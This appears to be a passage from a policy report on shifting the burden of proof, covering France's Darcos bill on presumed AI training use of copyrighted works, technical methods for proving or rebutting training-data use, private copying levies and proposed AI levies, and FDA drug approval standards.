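| Darcos bill (France) | An indication that makes use plausible | It cannot do so by disclosure alone; it must prove that it did not use the work | Passed by the Senate, stalled in the Assembly |
| European Parliament resolution | Incomplete transparency | A full list of protected works used | Non-binding |
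| TRAIN Act (US) | Ignoring a subpoena | Answering the subpoena | Bill before Congress |

The American trigger is the easiest to verify, since a court can tell whether a developer answered. It also doesn't affect developers who keep honest records. Its weakness is that a developer could hand over records that omit one dataset, and the author would have to show that something was missing.

### A proven use may still be lawful

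If the provider cannot rebut the presumption, the author has established that the provider used her novel, but not yet that the use was unlawful. The French presumption leaves open whether the use was an infringement, fell under an exception or was licensed, as the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright stresses.

The provider would probably rely on the text-and-data-mining exception. According to the Conseil d'État, the judge would then examine whether the use counted as reproduction, whether the provider had lawful access to the work, whether the author had properly reserved her rights, and whether the copying harmed the work's normal exploitation. An author who never reserved her rights could win on the question of use and still receive nothing.

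The law is also unsettled on whether the exception covers training generative models. A Hungarian court has asked the EU's Court of Justice about a chatbot and press content, and Maurel expected an answer in early 2027. A broad reading of the exception would make any presumption of use much less valuable. Under a narrow reading, proving use would come close to proving infringement.

American courts consider whether a use is fair. In June 2025, in a case that authors brought against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a language model on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Under that ruling, a presumption that Anthropic had trained on a particular book would have done little to help the book's author, because liability depended on where the copies came from.

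### How could a provider prove that a work is absent?

Training text is an ordinary collection of files before a model learns from it, and a provider that kept the files can search them to show that a given work was not used. The Allen Institute for AI's tool OLMoTrace matches passages of a model's output against trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of its training text within seconds, and a provider could search for a novel in the same way. Opponents of the bill say that rebuttal is impossible. Rudoni argues that nobody can show that a given work went unused among billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. That is true of the parameters, but a search of the training files doesn't rely on them.

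The search results can be hard to interpret. Suppose a provider searches its data for every 50-word passage of a novel and finds twelve, all of them in reviews. The bill sets no minimum for how much of a work must appear in the data to count as use. If one quoted passage is enough, almost every provider has used almost every famous book, and rebuttal is impossible. If only a substantial copy counts, the provider has a good defence. It must also look for copies that an exact search would miss, such as translations and badly scanned pages. For pictures and music, it needs digital fingerprints instead of matching words. Absence is easiest to show for an obscure work that nobody quotes.

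The court must also trust that the files are complete. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud propose that developers keep a record of the training run, including the data, the code and copies of the model saved during training. An inspector can then repeat parts of the run and check that the results match. This could expose a developer that had lied about a large share of its data. But one missing novel among trillions of tokens would change the model so little that the inspector would probably not notice.

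Without the dataset, an outsider can only test the model. A membership-inference test measures how confidently a model predicts a text, on the theory that it better predicts text it was trained on. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues ran such tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters whose training data were public. In most settings the tests barely beat random guessing. The models had been trained on most texts only a few times, and texts outside the training data shared many phrases with the training texts.

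A hypothetical test might flag 10% of the works a model was trained on and 5% of those it was not. If there is a 50% chance that a work was in the training data, a flag raises that probability to about 67%, but the absence of a flag lowers it only to about 49%. Such a test might just help an author trigger a plausibility presumption, but it would barely help a provider rebut one.

Even the 5% false-alarm rate in that example is hard to establish. Zhang, Das and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) that nobody can measure it without knowing how the same model would have behaved if it had not been trained on the work. Retraining a large model to find out would be far too expensive. Researchers often compare older texts with ones published after the model's training ended, but the test may then be detecting only the age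 of the writing.

Authors with many works have better options for showing that a model was trained on them. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia et al., 2024) combines many weak signals across a whole collection. In the paper's experiments, this correctly distinguished collections used in training from collections held back, with no false alarms. The method needs comparable texts that the provider cannot have seen, such as unpublished drafts, which a newspaper might have but a poet with one book probably doesn't. Authors can also plant unique random strings in what they publish and later check whether a model assigns them unusually high probability, though this only works for future training.

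A model's ability to recite a work is stronger evidence that it was trained on that work. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few books almost entirely, including *1984*, but that models had not memorized most of the books tested. A long recitation is therefore good evidence of training, but a failure to recite a work does little to show that the model wasn't trained on it. Short recitations are weaker evidence than long ones, because a model can sometimes complete a passage word for word after learning only from fragments and near-copies of it, as Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025).

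The provider therefore depends on its own records. Maurel accepts this and expects the presumption to make developers document their sources, as companies in other industries do. This demand seems reasonable for models not yet trained, but it is harder to defend in pending cases, where a provider could lose because years earlier it deleted files that no law required it to keep.

### Cases that rightsholders won or settled anyway

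Two prominent cases succeeded without any presumption of use. In one, GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics in response to simple prompts, and on 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA. The court ruled out coincidence because of the lyrics' length and complexity. It also held that a model that has memorized lyrics contains a reproduction of them, which the text-and-data-mining exception does not cover.

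In *Amendement n° 24*, the deputy Bothorel (2026) proposed replacing the French presumption with a sentence recognising that memorization may count as reproduction, while noting that the judgment was not yet final. This would help authors whose lyrics or books models can recite, but most authors would still have to prove that their work was used.

In the case before Judge Alsup, the American authors used discovery to establish that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 works. The settlement concerned the pirated library, and the authors did not need to show what any model had learned from it.

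These cases count against the claim that authors can never prove use. But one set of claimants had a model that reproduced the works and the other had American discovery, and many authors have neither. Successful cases are also a limited guide, because authors with no evidence rarely sue. A presumption would matter most to those authors, provided they could find at least one plausible sign of use. Discovery abroad might supply it, since the Conseil d'État would accept documents from a foreign lawsuit as an indication.

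### Litigation, French companies and the government's doubts

Rudoni asks why a presumption is needed if a court-appointed expert can examine the training data. A claimant can already request such an expert. This is a good objection where the data still exist. But if the provider has deleted them, the expert finds nothing and the author loses under the ordinary rule, whereas under the bill the provider would bear the consequences.

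AI companies also predict many lawsuits, and Rudoni fears that opportunistic claimants will sue to extract settlements. Maurel replies that litigation is expensive for authors, and that providers who expect to bear the burden of proof will buy licences before anyone sues. The first argument is weak, because a presumption is meant to make suing easier. The second is more plausible, but a provider may buy a licence either because it used the work or because it has lost the records it would need to prove otherwise. The bill's supporters would regard both payments as progress, but only the first compensates an author for actual use.

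Mistral and the trade association Afnum were still opposing the bill in November 2026, according to Satellifacts' *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d'auteur* (2026). Industry groups warned that some models might become unavailable in France, though Boero (2026), in *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?*, noted that the groups did not name any. The deputy Midy (2026), in *Amendement n° 51*, worried that providers would exclude French works from their training data to avoid the legal risk, and wanted the government to study this. Excluding these works would satisfy authors who object to training, but it would defeat the aim of getting authors paid.

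Supporters answer that the presumption also covers foreign providers and that, unlike a flat-rate payment scheme, it leaves licence prices to negotiation. A Socialist deputy told the committee that Mistral was not the bill's target. However, the article makes no exception for Mistral or anyone else, and small developers may find licences harder to afford than large ones do.

The government's position has been ambiguous. In their joint statement *Présomption d'exploitation des contenus culturels par les IA* (2025), rightsholders credited an earlier culture minister, Rachida Dati, with prompting the bill. In June 2026, Maurel told the committee that some deputies, and even members of the executive, had taken up the companies' fears that the bill would burden organizations it was not aimed at. For example, the defence ministry or the public employment service, which merely use AI systems, would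 have to prove that they had not used protected works. He answered that organizations deploying a model could easily clear themselves. The bill's wording supports him at least in part, since the presumption applies to providers, but a public body that builds its own system on a bought model might count as a provider. In *Amendement n° AC3*, the deputy Bothorel sought to avoid this problem by limiting the bill to model providers, who are also the most likely to have the training data.

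## Levies on presumed private copying

Even with a presumption of use, an author still has to sue an AI provider and argue about particular works. Copyright law has dealt with hidden copying by people at home without such lawsuits. Since the 1960s, a growing number of countries have let individuals copy music, films and texts for themselves, and have charged a levy to the companies that supply the equipment. The levy is based on a presumption that buyers, as a group, use the equipment to make such copies.

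### From the phone maker to the rightsholder

The EU's 2001 copyright directive lets member states allow private, non-commercial copying on condition that rightsholders receive "fair compensation". In a state that allows this, a woman may copy her CDs onto her phone, but in principle she owes the musicians compensation because her copying harms them. Billing her is impractical, so the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) allows governments to charge the businesses that make or import the equipment, and those businesses can recover the money through their prices.

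In France a commission sets the tariff. According to minutes published by the Ministère de la Culture (2026), the calculation starts from the price of a new work and the share of that price that goes to rightsholders. It then values a private copy at a fraction of a new work, historically 15%. This gives a reference rate for each type of work, and the theoretical levy is

reference rate × average number of copies from lawful sources / average storage capacity.

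Suppose rightsholders receive 60 cents from the sale of a song, and a copy is worth 15% of that, or 9 cents. If surveys find that the average phone has 100 gigabytes of storage and holds 50 copied songs, the levy comes to €4.50 per phone, or 4.5 cents per gigabyte.

The charge rises with storage. Copie France's *Barèmes de rémunération pour copie privée applicables au 1er janvier 2026* (2026), the price list of the company that collects the French levy, sets the charge at 50 cents for a new phone with up to 135 megabytes of memory and €1.50 for one in the next bracket. For refurbished phones, which France has included in the levy since July 2021, the rates are 30 and 90 cents.

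The money then passes through one or more collecting societies. GEMA's *What is the ZPÜ* explains that in Germany a joint body claims it from manufacturers and importers and passes it to nine societies, which pay their members. CFC's *Copie privée numérique* (2025) reports that the CFC, which distributes the French press's small share of the levy to publishers, received €2.82 million from Copie France in 2024. It set aside a quarter for cultural projects, took a 3% fee from the remainder and held back a small reserve, which left about €2.04 million for publishers, or 72% of what it received. The fee covers only the CFC's stage, and Copie France has its own costs.

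### What the Court of Justice allows governments to presume

The leading case is the CJEU's *Padawan SL v Sociedad General de Autores y Editores de España (SGAE)* (2010). SGAE, a Spanish collecting society, had demanded the levy on blank discs and MP3 players from the company Padawan. The court tied the amount of compensation to the harm that private copying causes authors. It allowed copying to be presumed for private buyers, but not for equipment clearly reserved for other uses.

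Sellers often don't know who will end up using a memory card, so Austria charged the first seller of every blank disc and card, whoever the buyer was, and offered refunds afterwards. Its collecting society claimed almost €1.86 million from Amazon for the first half of 2004 alone. In *Amazon v Austro-Mechana* (2013), the CJEU accepted this kind of system, provided that practical difficulties justify charging everyone and that people who are owed a refund can get it without excessive difficulty. National courts have to check, among other things, how easy the refund is to claim and how well the scheme publicises it.

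The court also let Austria presume that an individual who buys recording media will use them privately, provided that the presumption is rebuttable. To rebut it, a buyer must show that the purpose is not private. A photographer who uses her memory cards only for work therefore has a case for a refund, but a private user who never copies anything does not.

When the case returned to Austria, a commercial court in Vienna dismissed the collecting society's claims at first instance, partly because the right to a refund was largely unknown, as DWW's *Austrian court dismisses claim against Amazon for payment of private copying levies* reported.

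In the CJEU case *Copydan v Nokia* (2015), Nokia argued that the memory cards in its phones rarely held copies that required compensation. The court held that copying need not be a card's main function, because the *Padawan* presumption extends to every function of a device, but that the importance of copying should affect the amount of compensation. Where users rarely copy, the harm may be minimal and the government need not require any payment. Each country sets its own threshold for minimal harm.

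Under *Copydan*, a country also cannot make a customer's registration with the collecting society a condition of the exemption for business sales. It cannot use a levy to compensate for copies made from unlawful sources either.

Even so, a business may find the presumption hard to rebut. Germany also charges manufacturers for media that end up with businesses. According to minutes of the Ministère de la Culture (2026) on a case that reached the CJEU as *Bluechip*, the charge applies unless business buyers prove that the media are clearly reserved for uses other than private copying and that any private copying is minimal.

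The factual basis for the presumption is also changing, because many people now stream music and films instead of copying them. Dutch collecting societies wanted computer makers such as HP and Dell to pay for the playlists and episodes that subscribers save for offline use. On 16 April 2026 the CJEU ruled that these are not, in principle, private copies. The streaming service makes the file, encrypts it and can delete it. Rightsholders already license the file, so they suffer no harm that needs compensation. Wolters Kluwer's *Streaming Without Copying* (2026) suggests that the same reasoning may undermine levies on set-top boxes, where the television provider usually controls the recordings.

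In Austria the levy is expanding to cloud storage. In December 2025 the Supreme Court decided that companies providing it to customers in the country must in principle pay, even if their data centres are abroad. DORDA's *Storage Media Levy* notes that the decision left unclear which services count as cloud storage.

### Who overpays

Suppose a country charges €5 on each of a million phones. Businesses buy a fifth of the phones and claim refunds on half of those. The collecting society takes in €5 million, repays €0.5 million and keeps €4.5 million. A ninth of what it keeps, €0.5 million, is money the businesses could have reclaimed but didn't.

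Small firms probably bear most of this overcharge, because their refunds are too small to justify the paperwork. A company with 2,000 phones can recover €10,000, but a plumber with three phones can recover only €15. An exemption at the point of sale would help, but the seller would have to establish who the buyer was.

The overcharge also excludes levies paid by private buyers who never copy, since these are not legally mistaken. If half of the 800,000 private buyers in this example copy nothing, they pay €2 million in total, four times what the businesses lose.

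Correcting errors also costs money. Refund claims in France are increasing, and a speaker quoted in minutes of the Ministère de la Culture (2025) said they occupied a large part of Copie France's team. A levy is cheap to run partly because nobody examines individual cases, but each refund claim requires some of that examination.

### Revenue, cost and litigation

Private copying levies raised €1.06 billion worldwide in 2024, most of it in Europe, according to CISAC's *New Private Copying Global Study highlights the continued importance of private copying* (2026). CISAC is an international confederation of authors' societies, which receive levy money, so it has an interest in presenting levies favourably. France collects about €250 million a year. CISAC counts 51 countries with a levy system, up from 38 in 2017. Of the 51, 31 are in Europe and 13 in Africa.

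Although more countries now have private copying levies, the *Private Copying Global Study 2026* (2026) finds that revenue in 2023–2024 was similar to that of 2007–2010 after inflation. For most creators, the levies supplement other income. Private copying brought authors' societies €379 million, or 3% of their total collections, according to CISAC.

Supporters and critics disagree about how much consumers pay. CISAC puts the median cost at €3.19 per person per year in a household with many devices and €1.14 in one with few. *The case for copyright levies reform* (2024), by the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, puts the total levies on 14 devices owned by a family of four at €147.60 in Germany, €131.60 in France, €32.80 in the Netherlands and zero in Finland.

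Much of the gap comes from the difference in units. A family that replaced all 14 devices every four years would pay about €9 per person per year in Germany and €2 in the Netherlands. The levy is small everywhere, but Germans pay several times CISAC's median. DIGITALEUROPE also complains that subscribers pay once for streaming and again through the levy, which is harder to dismiss after the April 2026 ruling.

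Finland charges nothing on devices because it compensates rightsholders from the state budget. This avoids overcharging particular buyers and makes refunds unnecessary. It also leaves creators exposed to budget cuts, and in 2024 the government halved the payment to €5.5 million a year.

Levies have not ended litigation either. With a levy, authors do not have to sue their listeners, but collecting societies and manufacturers have spent years arguing over which products the levy covers. The Danish society Copydan claimed payment for memory cards that Nokia imported between 2004 and 2009, and the CJEU answered the Danish court's questions only in 2015. In 2022 a Danish court held the state liable because its levy scheme had conflicted with EU law. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the rightsholders' organisation asked for about €175 million and won far less.

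### Why the American levy covers so little

The United States also has a levy, under the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Manufacturers and importers of digital audio recorders pay 2% of the price, normally between $1 and $8 per device, and those who supply blank digital audio media pay 3%. In return, the Act bars copyright suits against consumers who use such equipment to copy music non-commercially. It also requires the recorders to include a system that blocks copies of copies.

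Congress wrote the Act with digital tape recorders in mind. It covers only devices designed or marketed primarily for making digital audio copies, which excludes ordinary computers. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, because it copied its files from a computer's hard drive, and the Act's definition of a digital musical recording excludes a drive that also holds computer programs. Phone makers have never paid the levy on their phones.

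A levy depends on a list of products, and the list goes out of date. Canada still sets tariffs only on blank audio media. Japan has not kept its list up to date, and its levy revenue has dropped sharply. CISAC estimates that extending Japan's levy to smartphones, tablets and computers could raise up to €212.7 million a year. France's levy covers such devices. Its revenue tripled between 2001 and 2021, and phones and tablets now account for nearly 80% of it, according to the Ministère de la Culture.

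### Proposals to charge AI companies

A levy on AI is attractive because it would pay authors without anyone having to prove that a particular novel was in a training dataset. The copyright scholar Martin Senftleben proposed one in 2023. Under his proposal, providers of generative AI would pay a lump sum because their systems produce text, pictures and music that can replace human work. Collecting societies would use the money to support human authors through social and cultural funds.

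Senftleben's charge applies to what the systems produce, so a provider could not avoid it by training outside Europe. Nobody has to work out which works the model learned from, either. The disadvantage is that payments do not depend on whose works were used. A novelist whose books helped train every major model might receive nothing directly, while a younger writer whose books no model has used might receive a grant.

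Indirect payment has a precedent in *Amazon*, where the CJEU let Austria send half of its levy revenue to social and cultural institutions, provided that the institutions actually benefit rightsholders and do not discriminate. The court reasoned that nobody can determine which user copied which work. But that levy compensated for copying, whereas Senftleben's would compensate for competition from machines, a harm that copyright does not normally cover.

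In December 2025, a committee set up by India's industry department published a working paper proposing a mandatory licence for AI training. Developers could train on any protected work they had lawful access to, and rightsholders could not refuse. Developers would pay royalties as a share of the revenue from their AI systems, at a rate set by a government-appointed committee, and a single national body would collect the money. The technology industry association Nasscom dissented and argued for a text-and-data-mining exception instead. The department invited public comment on the paper and extended the consultation into February 2026.

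Under the Indian design, unlike a phone levy, the payer is also the user of the works. But as with a phone levy, the payment does not depend on which works were used, or how many. This flat rate removes the need for proof, but it also removes the incentive to copy less. A developer that trained mainly on public-domain text would apparently owe the same share of its revenue as one that copied every novel it could find.

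The European Parliament rejected this approach in its resolution of March 2026, opposing any framework that gives AI providers a global licence for training in exchange for a flat-rate payment. It wants rightsholders to remain free to refuse a licence or negotiate their own price, and it asks the European Commission to help set up voluntary collective licences in each sector. In the same paragraph, however, Parliament asks the Commission to look for a way of paying immediately for past uses. A provider cannot negotiate permission for copying it did years ago, so some form of standard payment for those uses may be hard to avoid.

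The case for extending private-copying levies to AI depends on why the copying is hard to charge for. The CJEU accepted levies because millions of private copiers are impossible to identify. AI companies are few and well known, and newspapers have already sold them licences. As in the streaming case, rightsholders who can license a use don't need a levy to compensate them for it. This favours the Parliament's position for large publishers. It is less convincing for a poet with one book. Her licence might be worth less than the cost of negotiating it, and she still cannot show that a provider used her work. Voluntary collective licensing would reduce the negotiating cost but would not solve the problem of proof, because a provider that denies using her poems has little reason to buy the licence.

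### Paying without changing behaviour

A levy assumes that the use will continue and gives people no reason to stop. This doesn't matter when people copy their own CDs, because European governments do not want them to stop, but it is a serious defect if the aim is to prevent harm.

Suppose a safeguard would cost an AI developer €10 million and reduce the probability of a €5 billion disaster by one percentage point. It would prevent an expected loss of €50 million, so installing it would benefit society on balance. But a developer that owes a levy of 2% of its revenue would spend €10 million on the safeguard and still owe the same levy. If its liability instead varied with the harm, the safeguard could save it up to €50 million in expected damages.

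A levy raises prices, so people may buy a little less of the product. It also discourages whatever the tariff measures. A charge per gigabyte gives manufacturers a slight reason to offer less storage, and a charge on computing power would give AI developers a slight reason to train smaller models. Two models of the same size can have very different safeguards, however, which limits how useful that incentive would be for reducing danger.

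A regulator could instead charge each developer according to the danger its model poses, as an insurer sets premiums. This would give developers a financial reason to add safeguards, but the regulator would need evidence of how dangerous each model was and a rule for developers who could not provide it. A flat levy is simpler because it doesn't require that evidence.

The American Act of 1992 limited copying by prohibiting the sale of recorders without a technical control, and did not rely on its royalty to do so. A safety levy could similarly fund public testing or compensation for victims, while separate rules determined which models developers could release. With a levy alone, a developer could pay the charge and release a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

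## Drug approval: no sale until safety and efficacy are shown

American law keeps a new drug off the market until the regulator, the FDA, accepts it as safe and effective. The manufacturer bears the burden of proof, so it must supply the studies, and its application fails if the evidence is inconclusive.

### How the burden grew

In 1937 an American company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than a hundred people died. No law had required the company to test it. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

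This burden was weaker than it sounds. The manufacturer had to produce evidence, but its drug was approved automatically unless the FDA rejected it within sixty days (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, 1978).

Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, nearly reached the American market through that default. The FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey blocked it by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the review period. The 1938 safety rule had therefore worked, though narrowly. Public alarm still led Congress to pass a stalled reform bill in 1962. The bill's main addition was a requirement to prove efficacy, which had not been the problem with thalidomide.

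The 1962 amendments also gave the FDA control over trials in humans and effectively ended automatic approval. Since then, if the FDA is slow to decide, the drug stays off the market.

### From animal tests to a decision

A company that wants to test a drug in people must first send the FDA its animal results and a plan for the trials. At this stage silence still favours the company, which may begin after thirty days unless the FDA objects. Testing normally has three phases:

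1. Phase I gives the drug to between 20 and 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose and look for side effects.
2. Phase II gives it to as many as several hundred patients, to look for signs that it works and to choose a dose.
3. Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand patients.

The company then applies for approval. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, it must submit full reports of the studies of the drug's safety and effectiveness, along with the drug's composition, manufacturing methods and proposed label. Because the reports must be full, the company cannot submit only its favourable studies. The FDA has 180 days, or longer if the company agrees, to approve the drug or offer the company a hearing.

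The standard of proof for efficacy is "substantial evidence". FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance document, quotes the legal definition, which requires adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug does what its label claims. A well-controlled trial has a comparison group and measures to reduce bias, such as assigning patients to treatments at random and hiding which treatment each patient received. The measured effect must also be large enough to matter to patients.

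The FDA requires a drug's benefits to outweigh its risks for the stated use. It does not require the drug to be harmless, since every drug has side effects. A side effect that would block approval of a headache pill may therefore be acceptable in a cancer drug.

Companies commonly design a trial so that a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing. For decades the FDA normally expected two successful trials. If the trials are independent, a useless drug's chance of passing both is 0.025 × 0.025, or 1 in 1,600.

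### The drugs that were already on sale

The efficacy requirement also applied to the more than 3,400 products that the FDA had approved between 1938 and 1962 on evidence of safety alone, so the agency had to find out which of them worked. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* describes how the agency hired the National Academy of Sciences to assess them, reviewed the Academy's reports and published its own findings. A manufacturer whose drug failed could ask for a hearing.

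By 1984 the FDA had found about 2,225 of these products effective for at least one use, according to figures reproduced in FDA Law Blog's *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*. It had found 1,051, or about three in ten, ineffective and had yet to decide on 167. Together the products had more than 16,000 claimed uses, and a product passed if the FDA found it effective for just one of them, so the number of ineffective products understates how many claims failed.

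In one case, a company sold products containing compounds from citrus fruit as a treatment for fragile blood vessels. An expert panel found no proof that the products were useful for any medical purpose. The company submitted no adequate trials and sued for an exemption, which the U.S. Supreme Court refused in *USV Pharmaceutical v. Weinberger* (1973). In a companion case, *Weinberger v. Hynson*, the Court confirmed that a manufacturer has a "threshold burden" of providing substantial evidence. The FDA may deny a hearing to a manufacturer that plainly has no such evidence, though Hynson had submitted enough to get one.

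Many manufacturers did not produce good evidence for drugs they had sold for years, sometimes decades, even though they now needed it to keep those drugs on the market. This is a fairly strong sign that they had none, and that doctors and patients had not been able to weed out these products by experience. Failing this review did not prove that a drug was useless, though, because some of the drugs may have worked but sold too little to justify the price of a trial.

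### Peltzman's estimate of the cost

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the harm done by the 1962 amendments. He counted new chemical entities, which are drugs whose active compound nobody had marketed before. Companies introduced an average of 42 a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

Peltzman estimated what would have happened without the amendments with a model in which the number of new drugs follows demand, measured by factors such as prescriptions filled outside hospitals and spending on doctors. He fitted the model to data from 1948 to 1962, projected it forward, and attributed the whole gap between the projection and the actual numbers to the amendments. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic magazine profile, he also found that the amendments doubled the cost of developing a drug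 and raised prices by about $50 million a year by reducing competition. After counting the benefits, he put the net loss at $300–400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

The assumption about the gap is the weak point because Peltzman's model leaves out the supply of new drugs. Anything that made discoveries harder or companies more cautious after 1962 therefore counts as an effect of the law. The FDA argued that researchers had used up the easy discoveries of the 1950s. Others thought that thalidomide had frightened companies and doctors, or that better safety science would have made testing more expensive anyway.

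Some evidence suggests that the productivity of drug research began to fall before 1962. Grabowski and colleagues estimate that the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research was already falling by about 10% a year in the late 1950s, although that figure is imprecise. The total number of new drugs was not falling, because companies were spending more on research. Peltzman's averages for the three four-year periods before 1963 are 39, 42 and 44 new drugs a year.

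New drugs were also becoming scarcer in Britain, which introduced safety reviews in 1963 but did not require proof of efficacy until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, new drugs per research dollar fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the British decline shows what would have happened in America anyway, the amendments account for the remaining factor of two. Using statistical models, Grabowski and colleagues similarly estimated that the amendments multiplied the cost of a new drug by 1.8 to 2.3, which is over a third of the total increase.

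This is more convincing than Peltzman's projection, though the British data include only two years from before 1962. Later figures also fit, since Britain's research productivity fell by more than half after it began requiring proof of efficacy, while American productivity fell by about a quarter.

Peltzman also considered whether the missing drugs were useless ones, in which case patients lost nothing, and found evidence against this. In ratings from hospitals, state assistance programmes and the American Medical Association, experts classed fewer than 10% of new chemical entities as ineffective, both before and after 1962. The share of drug spending that went to recently introduced compounds also fell from 20% to 5.5% in a decade, about as steeply as the number of such compounds. The loss of a few unpopular products would have barely affected that share.

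But sales measure what doctors prescribed, and doctors had also prescribed the thousand products that later failed the FDA's review. That review's failure rate of three in ten is hard to compare with Peltzman's 10%, because the review included many new combinations and versions of older compounds and required controlled trials, whereas Peltzman relied on expert opinion. Overall, the evidence indicates that the 1962 law roughly doubled the cost of a new drug and probably kept some good drugs off the market along with the bad ones.

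Higher failure rates during testing are similarly ambiguous. In the 1950s about one in three drugs that entered human trials reached the market, compared with fewer than one in ten by the early 1970s. Critics can interpret the difference as lost medicines, and the FDA's defenders as useless drugs that patients never had to pay for.

### One error rate for every disease

The usual 2.5% false-approval rate per trial is the same for every disease. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates the rate that would minimize harm to patients for each disease. An earlier version with the same title (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) describes the method in more detail.

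Let q be the probability that the drug works, N the number of people with the disease, and n the number of patients in each half of the trial. Let h be the harm that a useless drug's side effects do to each patient, and s the severity of the disease. The false-approval rate is α and the false-refusal rate is β. The expected harm is then

(1 − q) × h × (N × α + n) + q × s × N × (β + γ × n).

The first part covers useless drugs, which harm the n patients who take them in the trial and, if wrongly approved, everyone who takes them afterward. The second part covers effective drugs, where patients suffer if the regulator refuses the drug or a larger trial delays it. The small constant γ measures the harm from that delay. The optimal trial uses the size and pass mark that minimize the total.

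Montazerhodjat and Lo estimate severity on a scale from 0 to 1, using American data on deaths and disability. They set h at 0.07, the average severity of the adverse effects of medical treatment, and q at one half. A selection of their results shows how much the best rate varies:

| Disease | Severity (s) | Optimal false-approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
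| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The usual 2.5% threshold is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases in the study and too lenient for the other five. The 2019 version's ranges are similar, at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The intuition is that someone with untreatable pancreatic cancer loses little by trying a drug that doesn't work and a great deal by missing one that does.

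The numbers depend heavily on q. If only one in ten candidate drugs for pancreatic cancer worked, instead of one in two, the weight on false refusals relative to false approvals would fall from about 10 to about 1. The optimal rate would then be around 5%, judging by the model's 4.5% for a form of pneumonia with a similar ratio and similarly few patients.

The model also assumes that the approval standard doesn't affect which drugs companies test. A regulator that let 28% of useless drugs through would attract many more of them. By the screening condition α < C / V, a trial of a pancreatic cancer drug worth $1 billion if approved would have to cost over $280 million to deter a company that knew its drug was useless. Given both points, the argument for varying the standard with the disease still holds, but the argument for a rate as high as 28% does not.

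### One trial instead of two

The FDA has relaxed its standard for nearly all drugs. In February 2026 its commissioner, Marty Makary, and a senior colleague, Vinay Prasad, announced that one main trial plus supporting evidence would normally be enough. Under the June 2026 draft guidance, supporting evidence can come from trials in related diseases, trials of similar drugs or, if the main trial is highly persuasive, early-phase studies.

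Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's analysis, suggests that this may shift the burden onto the FDA to justify asking for a second trial. The manufacturer would still have to prove that the drug works, but it would have a stronger position in any dispute about how much proof is enough.

Approval on a single main trial was already common before the policy. BioPharma Dive reported that more than half of the new medicines approved in 2020 had only one. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined approvals from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 they were most often supported by one study. Even so, former senior FDA officials criticized how the agency had developed and announced the policy, according to Al-Faruque (2026) in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single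 pivotal trials for most drugs*.

The second trial matters more when fewer candidate drugs work. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 are effective, and each trial passes 90% of effective drugs and 2.5% of useless ones. With one trial, 90 effective and about 22 useless drugs pass, so a fifth of the approved drugs are useless. With two trials, 81 effective drugs and, on average, fewer than one useless drug pass. The second trial therefore keeps about 22 useless drugs off the market, but also nine effective ones. If half the candidates were effective, only about 3% of the drugs approved after one trial would be useless.

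The draft guidance acknowledges this, warning that the usual 2.5% threshold may be too lenient where there is little prior reason to expect a drug to work, and accepting a weaker result in some cases where flexibility is warranted. But requiring a second trial also discourages companies from testing drugs they know don't work. Suppose a trial costs $20 million, approval is worth $1 billion, and a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing. The company would gain $5 million on average if one trial were enough, but lose about $20 million if the drug had to pass two.

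### Faster and easier routes

Some drugs and most medical devices reach the market without meeting the full burden of proof. Since 1992 the FDA has granted accelerated approval to drugs for serious conditions based on a surrogate endpoint, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, such as longer life. The company must still provide substantial evidence of the drug's effect on the surrogate, and it normally has to confirm the real benefit after the drug is on sale.

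Accelerated approval therefore postpones part of the burden, and a company already earning money from a drug has little reason to hurry the confirmatory trial. In late 2022 Congress let the FDA require that this trial be under way before approval. Regular approvals also use surrogate evidence. Over the past two decades, most approvals of cancer drugs for adults were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses on such evidence, according to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*.

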